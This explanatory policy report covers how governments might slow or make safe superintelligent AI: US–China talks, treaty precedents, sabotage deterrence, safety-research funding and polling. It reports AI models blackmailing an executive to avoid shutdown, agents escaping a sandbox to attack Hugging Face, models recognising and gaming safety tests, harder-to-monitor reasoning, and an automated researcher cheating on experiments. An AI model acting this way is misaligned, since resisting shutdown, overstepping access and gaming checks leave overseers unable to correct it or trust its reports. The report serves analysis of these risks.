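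The channel could help prevent misunderstandings, such as China mistaking an attack on its computers by escaped American AI agents for a military operation. But Stan (2026) observes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what notice each side would give the other. A government also cannot warn of something it has not heard about. OpenAI saw its agents reaching the internet about two months before it began stopping them.

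Kratsios said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". On September 29 Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because doing so would make it harder for American companies to outdo Chinese ones.

Before the next round of talks in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on at least minimal guardrails but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

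Bessent was more definite the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the account from China's state news agency, Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control, but the account does not mention a military agreement (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). President Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. A wider pledge could prevent some accidental wars, but it would not limit what either country builds, and it assumes that people can still control the system.

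On November 9 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The two main rivals, the United States and China, did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

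| Measure | What it promises or requires | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Talks about risks and benefits | No limits on development |
| Incident channel | A way to send warnings | No published duty to send one |
| US–China military pledge | A person involved in major military operations | No published text or inspections |
| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts | No deadlines or common risk limits |
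| Guterres's appeal | A global framework within a year | No, it is a request |
| New American chip restrictions | Less Chinese access to advanced chips | Yes, under American law |

The only enforceable measure in the table is one the United States took against China three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen.

The small steps may still lead to larger agreements. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued its working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline, and within two months they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But the missile crisis had badly frightened both governments, and by late 2026 the American president, at least, had not had a similar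 scare over AI.

### How a large lead affects bargaining

In November Epoch AI compared Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Horinger has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. Other things being equal, a training run that took a month at Colossus 2 would take about 14 months at Horinger. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. However, the comparison overstates the gap between the two countries' AI models. Chinese developers can use many sites, and their best models are only months behind the best American ones.

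A large lead makes the leader less willing to stop. If the United States in the example above had a 90 percent chance of winning, it would prefer a joint halt only if it put p above about 8 percent, compared with 2 percent in an even race. China, with a 10 percent chance of winning, would prefer a joint halt even if it thought there was no danger of losing control.

Xi's calls for human control are therefore weak evidence that he fears superintelligence. A country that is behind has reason to favor restraint whether or not it fears superintelligence, and American officials have reason to suspect a trick. Trump's position also fits the model. In September he said the United States was ahead of every other country, including China, and that he wanted "to keep it that way", according to KSL.

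China might also reject a halt if it expected to catch up, because the agreement would keep it in second place. The United States could offer compensation, such as legal access to chips in return for inspections, but this would be worth most while China still needs American chips. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip they can buy with a license, because China was trying to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, Washington will have less to offer, and inspectors will have more factories to watch. The United States would get the best terms while it is ahead, when it feels the least need for a deal.

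### What earlier agreements suggest

Governments have agreed to give up dangerous technologies before, under very different conditions.

| Agreement | Could others detect cheating? | Military value of what states gave up | Time to agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Partly, through inspections | Very high | 10 years from Ireland's first proposal (1958–1968) | Nine countries have nuclear weapons |
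| Biological Weapons Convention | Hardly, since it has no inspectors | Low, in the American view | 4 years from a British proposal (1968–1972) | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its program |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | Yes, by measuring the air and tracking a few producers | None | 13 years from the first scientific warning (1974–1987) | Countries phased out about 99 percent of the substances |
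| UN Declaration on Human Cloning | Poorly | None | 8 years from the news of Dolly the sheep (1997–2005) | Not binding, but no confirmed birth of a cloned person |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most encouraging precedent for a halt, because the United States and the Soviet Union worked on it together during the Cold War. In 1963 President Kennedy had feared a world of 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. But the treaty let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, whereas a halt on superintelligence would require the leading countries to give something up themselves. India never joined the treaty, partly because it objected to the unequal terms, and China could object to a deal that preserved an American lead. Inspectors also failed to discover Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program until after the 1991 Gulf War.

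The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a treaty without inspections can fail. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 while running a weapons program that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from one of its military laboratories and killed more than 60 people. The United States had ended its own program before the treaty existed, because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs. Governments do see advanced AI as useful, so they would be much more tempted to cheat on a treaty that limited it.

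The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals worked best. It barred members from trading the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch. When emissions of one banned chemical rose again in the 2010s, scientists detected the increase in the atmosphere and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell. A halt on superintelligence could share two of the protocol's features, the small number of producers and the trade penalty for staying out. But chemical companies could sell substitutes, whereas nothing would replace all the benefits expected from superintelligence. Air sampling also can't detect a secret training run.

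Talks on a binding ban on human cloning failed because governments disagreed about what to ban. Nearly all opposed the birth of a cloned child, but some wanted to allow the cloning of embryos for medical research. The UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration. Negotiators on AI could easily disagree in the same way about what counts as superintelligence. Many countries banned cloning under their own laws anyway, and the restraint has lasted, which suggests that strong disapproval can partly substitute for a treaty. Restraint was easier because hardly anyone stood to gain money or power from a cloned baby.

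None of these agreements made the leading powers give up something both highly profitable and militarily valuable. They also took much longer than the year Guterres has proposed. The fastest precedent his supporters could cite is the ozone treaty, which governments signed a little over two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. By then diplomats had been discussing ozone for years, and companies were working on replacements for the chemicals that damaged it.

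### Keeping chips from rivals

Governments that do not expect an agreement can try to slow their rivals instead. The United States already does this with export controls that restrict which AI chips companies can sell to China. In November the Commerce Department extended them to chips in foreign data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. Export controls are more feasible than a treaty because they do not need China's consent, although smuggling weakens them.

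Export controls don't themselves make American systems safer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American. The controls lower the risk of losing control of AI mainly if the United States uses its longer lead to slow down. If its companies were 18 months ahead, they could spend a year on alignment and still be first, but with a six-month lead, a year's delay would put them behind. Amodei thinks safety research needs an extra year or two, which is longer than the lead American companies now seem to have.

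The American government also has to want to use its lead to be more cautious. Bessent calls that lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which is an argument for keeping it rather than giving it up for the sake of caution. Chip controls also encourage China to make its own chips and give it another grievance in any negotiation. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes a consultant who calls chip controls contentious and farm trade relatively easy to advance.

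### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rivals restrain each other through threats. They call the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the principle that neither side will start a nuclear war if both would be destroyed. Any country that makes a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The threat would work in stages:

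1. Each country spies on its rivals' AI projects.
2. If a project looks dangerous, rivals secretly disrupt it, for example by having an insider spoil a training run.
3. If that fails, they attack the data center or its power supply with hacking tools.
4. As a last resort, they strike it with missiles or bombs.

The paper argues that this situation largely exists already, because data centers are vulnerable and major powers have the means to attack them. It recommends that governments make the stages clear in advance and put data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. The threat is believable because a rival's success could do so much harm. In the example with p at 5 percent, a country that holds back while its rival races has an expected score of −107, so it would accept considerable risks to stop the rival.

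The main weakness is that nobody knows exactly when to act. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas this kind of deterrence would require acting against research that advances gradually and in secret. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could not say precisely how much AI was speeding up research. A foreign spy agency would know less, and might strike too early or too late. Saboteurs would also have trouble finding all the research if it were spread over many small sites.

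Sabotage could cause the disaster it aims to prevent. Hackers who broke into a laboratory might disable the software that monitors its AI agents or release a model's weights. The threat of sabotage might still delay development, especially when directed at a few huge data centers. It would do so more reliably if countries could show one another that their projects were harmless, but that would require much of the same verification as a treaty.

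### Could enforcing a halt start a nuclear war?

Yudkowsky and Soares would accept bombing a forbidden data center as a last resort, even one that belonged to a nuclear power. Ball doubts that the great powers would trust one another to use such force properly. He implies that China, for example, would object if the United States attacked North Korea over AI research.

The treaty's supporters reply that any attack the governing council approved would have China's consent, because under the MIRI researchers' draft the council acts only when both the United States and China agree. They also expect that clear rules, announced in advance, would make an attack unnecessary, because no government would spend billions on a data center that it expected to lose. Yudkowsky argues more broadly that some risk of nuclear war is worth running. He wrote in *Time* in 2023 that preventing extinction by AI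 should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, because a nuclear war would leave survivors.

Whether that reply succeeds depends on the numbers. Suppose that a nuclear war would kill 2 billion people and that extinction would kill all 8 billion. A strike would then save lives on average if

8 × (reduction in the chance of extinction) > 2 × (chance of nuclear war)

If a strike had a 10 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points to be worth the risk. Only the reduction achieved by one strike on one project counts. If the target rebuilt the project underground within two years, that reduction might seem small even to someone nearly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone.

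Past cases give some support to each side. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, all without a nuclear war. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, though, and after 1981 Iraq secretly expanded its program. Ukraine destroyed Russian strategic bombers with drones in 2025, so even an attack on a nuclear power's forces does not always bring nuclear retaliation. But in 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program before its first test and decided against it.

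Even without a treaty, a government that believed its rival was months from controlling a superintelligence might attack on its own, with no agreed rules and little warning. MIRI's defenders can fairly ask critics to compare the risk of war under a treaty with this risk, not with zero. Their case is strongest for smaller countries, most of which could not build a large data center if treaty members refused to sell them chips, so members would rarely need to use force. It is weakest for a country that can make its own chips and defend them with nuclear weapons. China is already close to that position, and the United States, if it left the treaty, would have nuclear weapons and the world's largest stock of AI chips.

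## Would more money for safety research make AI safe in time?

Governments can pay for safety research without a treaty, China's consent or an order for any company to stop building AI. Few people object to it, even among those who think the danger is slight. That makes it one of the most feasible remedies, but whether it would work is much less certain. Researchers would have to find methods that keep a superintelligent system under control before a company builds one.

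### What the money would buy

Most technical safety research aims to produce one of the following:

- Training methods that give a model reliable aims, so that it behaves well even in situations its makers did not foresee.
- Tools for reading a model's internal workings, a field called interpretability. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, include detecting and monitoring unsafe reasoning among its possible uses.
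- Tests for dangerous behavior, such as an invented situation in which a model could get what it wants by deceiving someone.
- Mathematical proof that a piece of software has a certain property, such as never crashing. Engineers call this formal verification.

Only better training changes what a model tries to do. Tests and interpretability help people notice that something is wrong, but that lowers the risk only if people act on what they find. Proofs can strengthen the ordinary software around a model, such as the supposedly isolated environment that OpenAI's agents escaped before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

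### What governments, foundations and companies spend

Nobody publishes a reliable total for spending on AI safety research. AI companies probably do much of this research, but they rarely report what it costs. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives a 2024 figure of £1.3 billion for Google DeepMind, but this covers the whole laboratory, not just its safety teams, and leaves out most of the computing costs for its Gemini models.

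Companies may not give safety research the resources they promise. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new team meant to work out how to align superintelligence within four years. The company dissolved the team ten months later. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said it had struggled to get enough computing power.

Funding from outside the companies is small. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a leading funder of the field, offered about $40 million in grants for technical research. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post written partly with AI, claims that spending is less than a thousandth of the economically sensible level. The post puts the low end of that level at $290 billion a year for the United States, which implies that current spending is below $290 million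 a year.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together invested about $400 billion in capital projects in 2025, much of it in data centers for AI. That is about $1,400 for every dollar of safety research, if safety research received the full $290 million. The comparison is rough, because the $400 billion also paid for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, while the $290 million probably leaves out a lot of research inside companies. But even if the true ratio were ten times smaller, it would still be about $140 to $1.

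The Alignment Project, a public program run by Britain's AI Security Institute, began in July 2025 with £15 million from the British government and partners including Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million and for free time on Amazon's computers. The computer time matters because few universities can afford experiments on large models. To bring in people from other fields, the institute also invited proposals from cryptographers, game theorists, cognitive scientists and others.

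By February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and other contributors had raised the fund to £27 million, and the institute had chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries. If those projects received the whole fund, each would get £450,000, enough to pay a small team for a year or two. At their 2025 rate, the four technology companies invest the equivalent of the whole fund in less than an hour. The program shows that a government can quickly set up such research and attract partners. It is too early to know whether any of the projects will lower the risk, and some of the money comes from companies whose systems the research is meant to make safe.

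### The economic case for spending more

American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 per person

which is more than a year of US economic output per head, about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it would be $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of output. The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, compares this with the COVID pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent.

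The $100,000 is the value of removing the risk completely. Spending that much may not be justified, because the money might remove only part of the risk, or none. Jones therefore built a model whose result depends on how well the spending works.

In the model, people divide their income for ten years between ordinary consumption and reducing the risk from AI. At the end of the ten years, either everyone dies or everyone survives and enjoys the rest of their lives. Jones assumes that companies will develop AI in any case, and his main results place no value on future generations. The chance of extinction after spending x is

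δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α measures how quickly money removes that share. People should keep spending until another dollar would do them more good as consumption. If s is the share of income they spend on safety, that point comes when

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1 percent, multiplying these by the value of a life gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, which would justify spending about 1.8 percent of GDP.

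For his main calculation, Jones assumes that the initial risk is 1 percent, that money could remove at most half of it, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk only to 0.67 percent. The table shows how changing each assumption separately affects the result.

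| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money could remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

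Very effective research would justify less spending than the main case, because a smaller sum would do most of the job. But if research is ineffective enough, the best amount drops to nothing. This happens, approximately, when

ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years of spending, and W is what it would be worth to remove all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main case this comes to 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, it would be 0.6, and people should spend nothing. The same is true if the initial risk is 0.1 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. On average the best amount was 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero.

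Nobody has measured ξ or φ, so governments can't use the model to decide how much to spend on research. Its results also apply to any economic sacrifice for safety, including the growth lost by slowing AI development, much as people gave up growth during the pandemic. Research alone could hardly use such sums. One percent of US GDP is more than NASA's share of GDP in 1966, at the height of the Apollo program.

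A modest increase is much easier to justify. If the United States spent another $1 billion, the money would pay for itself by lowering the chance of everyone in the country dying by about 3 in 10 million:

$1 billion ÷ (340 million people × $10 million) ≈ 0.0000003

Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes in general. Their case doesn't rely on longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the distant future matters enormously, which could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. This argument is persuasive unless the extra billion pays for research that does nothing or helps companies build dangerous systems sooner.

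### How hard is the problem?

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. He uses a scale by his colleague Chris Olah, on which making AI safe might be about as hard as building the steam engine, landing on the moon, or solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem open since 1971.

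More money would help most if making AI safe is like the moon landing, where engineers knew roughly what to build but needed a huge budget to build it. If it is like developing the steam engine, companies will probably solve it while making products that work. If it is like P versus NP, no budget can guarantee an answer by a given date. The evidence so far comes from systems much weaker than superintelligence, but it gives some idea of where more work leads to progress.

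### Does good behavior carry over to new situations?

In 2025 Anthropic put AI models into invented dilemmas. In one, a model reading a company's emails learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes tried to blackmail him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced Claude's behavior mainly to a gap in its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations and hardly covered situations in which a model acts on its own.

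They then tried to fix the problem in older Claude models. Across three dilemmas, one model misbehaved 22 percent of the time. Training it on thousands of examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the AI explaining its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

Training the model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas worked better still. It brought misbehavior close to zero with a small fraction of the data, even though the AI in these examples faced no temptation. The quality of the advice mattered, because the misbehavior rate was 19 percent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The benefits of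 such documents lasted through further training by trial and reward.

These experiments are good evidence that safety research can make progress on a specific problem, but they also show how its results can mislead. A model trained on near-copies of the test stopped blackmailing people but did no better on separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought the model much safer than it was.

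Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also works at Anthropic and wrote seven months after Kutasov and colleagues. The two accounts are compatible because some methods generalized well and others did not, but researchers still can't reliably predict which will.

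The successful methods were not designed to prevent the kind of cheating that led to the July attack. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They call the alignment of superintelligent models "still an unsolved problem".

### Can researchers tell whether a method has worked?

Models already recognize some safety tests. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the work of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 percent for misaligned behavior on tests because it recognized them as tests. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved more often. Interpretability therefore revealed a problem that the test results alone did not show.

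Reading a model's written reasoning is an easier way to find such problems, but it may be getting less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If this trend continues, developers will depend more on tools for examining a model's internals directly.

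Researchers disagree about how much these tools can reveal. Nanda and Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain that the Google DeepMind team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and toward problems where it can measure whether its work is useful. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more hopeful. Early researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons, a network's basic units, in the last layer of a well-known image model. Cammarata found that after ordinary improvements to the model's design, 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. His working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons even in very large language models. Even if he is right, researchers could know what each neuron responds to without knowing what billions of them will do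 together in a new situation.

Nobody can yet test any of these methods on a system smarter than its testers. Researchers can imitate the problem by having a weak model supervise a strong one. In 2023 OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, and GPT-4 still showed much of its extra ability on language tasks. This is encouraging, but GPT-4 had no known reason to deceive its supervisor, and a superintelligent system might have one.

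### What software proofs can protect

Proof offers more certainty than testing because it can cover every case, but it used to be too expensive for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude produced proofs of security properties for 123 widely used software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years.

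Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* why AI is well suited to this work. A small, separate program checks the proofs and rejects the invalid ones, so it doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense on its first attempts. People have to trust only the checker and the statement that the AI proved, not the AI itself.

The statements in the October project were narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that they covered 239 small test programs, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a simplified model of a computer. Wider use of such proofs could make it harder for an AI to break out of its test environment or for thieves to steal its weights. But nobody knows how to write "this model will never try to escape human control" as a mathematical statement about billions of weights, so the checker cannot yet verify it. Better security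 measures also do little if a system can persuade an employee to bypass them.

### Could AI do the research?

AI might overcome the shortage of researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's safety rules. For each problem, Claude searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip, checked the model's scores on public safety tests and tried to improve them.

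The researchers also asked 28 experienced people to develop methods for the same tests, giving each person up to eight hours. The best AI methods beat theirs and also worked on a test the AI had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the AI human ideas to start from did not improve its results.

The headline of Four Signals' *Anthropic's Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026) overstates the result, since the methods reduced the failures without eliminating them. The headline also reports that Claude tried to cheat 2.4 percent of the time. At that rate, a company that ran 10,000 such experiments might have to catch about 240 attempts at cheating.

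Catching them is feasible when a test can measure success, which is why Chen and colleagues chose these problems. They cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that an automated researcher could be dangerous on work that people find hard to judge, because its mistakes would go unnoticed. Much of the work on superintelligence is hard to judge. For example, an AI could propose a method for keeping a superintelligent successor honest, and no public test could show whether the method would work.

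The need for human judgment also limits how much time AI can save. Suppose that checking takes 20 percent of the time in a safety project and people must do it themselves, while AI makes the rest ten times faster. The project then takes

0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10 = 0.28

of its former time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI could not make it more than 5 times as fast. Research on making AI more capable may speed up more, because a developer can often check it by looking at a score. AI assistance could then widen the gap between what AI can do and what people know about controlling it, unless companies deliberately gave more of that assistance to safety work.

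### Too few people and too little time

Stephen McAleese, who tracks the growth of the field, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety. If they shared 1 percent of US GDP, each would have nearly $500 million a year. Long before funding reached that level, extra money would mostly raise salaries and pay for weaker projects. Funders can attract scientists from other fields, as the Alignment Project does, and buy more computing power for current researchers. But a doctorate typically takes about five years, and even the Alignment Project announced its first grants about seven months after its launch. In September 2026, Amodei feared that a dangerous group of agents might appear within 6 to 12 months.

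Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Training models on human feedback, which safety researchers helped develop, turned erratic text generators into useful chatbots and helped start the commercial race. The automated researchers in Chen and colleagues' study practiced designing and running training experiments, a skill that can also be used to make models more capable. Funders can reduce this problem by favoring work with less commercial value, such as tests for deception. They can't avoid it completely, because a model that reliably does what its makers intend is also a better product.

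A slowdown would give researchers more time. In Jones's model, if the danger arrives in 5 years, the best choice is to spend 16.9 percent of GDP a year, which leaves a risk of 0.78 percent. If it arrives in 20 years, the best choice falls to 10.2 percent a year and the risk to 0.62 percent. The model probably understates the value of time, because it assumes that a dollar spent quickly buys as much safety as one spent slowly. In practice, researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

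## Does informing the public lead to action?

Elected governments are unlikely to impose a slowdown unless voters want one. Public education tries to create that demand. It can lower the risk from superintelligence only indirectly, through a chain of four steps:

1. People learn about the risk and take it seriously.
2. They care enough for it to affect their votes.
3. They press politicians to act.
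4. Politicians adopt measures that reduce the risk.

Most people in the United States already tell pollsters that they take the risk seriously. There is much less evidence that this concern leads to action.

### What Americans tell pollsters

In a September 2026 survey, about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, 73 percent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a Politico poll the same month found that most Americans think AI could destroy humanity.

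How many people seem to want a halt depends on the question asked. The table compares answers to Quinnipiac's questions with results from *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026), *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), and *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026).

| View | Who answered | Share who agree | Source |
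|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | Adults | 86% | Quinnipiac |
| Congress should pass the Sanders–Casar bill | Voters | 68% | Common Dreams |
| AI is developing too fast | Adults | 64% | Bull |
| Companies should not build superintelligence | Voters | Over half | Mousicos |
| Companies should slow down | Adults | 47% | Quinnipiac |
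| Companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety | Adults | 30% | Quinnipiac |

The last two rows come from a single question with four possible answers. If the two surveys sampled similar people, at least 38 of the 68 percent who backed the Sanders–Casar bill would not choose to stop when offered milder options. These answers can be consistent, because someone might want to ban superintelligence but only slow down other AI development. But people may also back a bill because the only alternative offered is to do nothing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, another poll from September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

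The 86 percent support for safety standards is more convincing, because the question included a drawback of having them. It left out other drawbacks that opponents would raise in a real campaign, such as falling behind China.

Survey results also depend on who answers. A one-sentence statement from 2023 says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that 70 percent of American voters agreed with it in 2023, but only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024.

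Public concern about AI includes fear of misuse as well as fear of losing control of it. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. The July attack did not make Americans much more pessimistic about AI in general. In September, 53 percent expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

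### Can information change people's minds?

The best evidence comes from three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, which Hoes and Gilardi (2025) describe in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They randomly divided participants into groups, one of which read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

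The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 6 to 7 percent of its range. On a scale from 1 to 10, the rise was 0.31 points, which could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests. So a few headlines can change beliefs slightly. But the experiments date from early 2024, and people who have since read about real attacks by AI agents may respond differently.

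A longer and more personal message may have a larger effect. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, then discussed counterarguments with the physicist Greg Kestin. They surveyed the audience before and after the event, asking how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies continued largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from about 51 to 57 percent. Those who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

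This is weak evidence that such talks persuade the public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction and was already far more worried than AI researchers, whose median estimate in a 2023 survey was 5 percent. The study had no control group, the speaker helped write it, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Kestin and Soares acknowledge self-selection and social pressure. They measured opinions immediately after the event, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

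Reaching many people through talks would also be slow. About 180 people attended, so reaching even 1 percent of American adults would take roughly 15,000 talks of that size. Videos and news reports reach more people, but probably persuade each person less.

### Do worried people vote on AI?

Political scientists use the word salience for how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Public agreement often changes little when an issue has low salience. For example, more than 80 percent of Americans have for many years supported background checks on all gun sales, but Congress has not required them.

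Brent Buchanan, who heads the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that AI came last among the issues driving people's votes in the November 2026 elections, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. Both results can be right, since a voter may have several major reasons but only one main reason. Most Republicans told CBS that they did not want a new data center in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. A politician can therefore disagree with voters about AI and still keep their votes.

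Voters had more influence where they could decide on data centers directly. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, passing 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them and defeating 13 that would have helped developers build. Public anger can therefore block specific projects, although a developer may be able to build elsewhere.

The anger was mostly about higher electricity bills, water use and damage to the environment, rather than superintelligence. Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily thinks broader anxiety about AI also played a part. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told *Newsweek*'s panel that voters felt the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about any one thing AI was doing. People who feel this way could support a ban on superintelligence, but could just as easily support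 cheaper electricity or rules on layoffs.

Campaign spending is another sign of how much AI mattered. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups with an interest in AI policy spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation. The other, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

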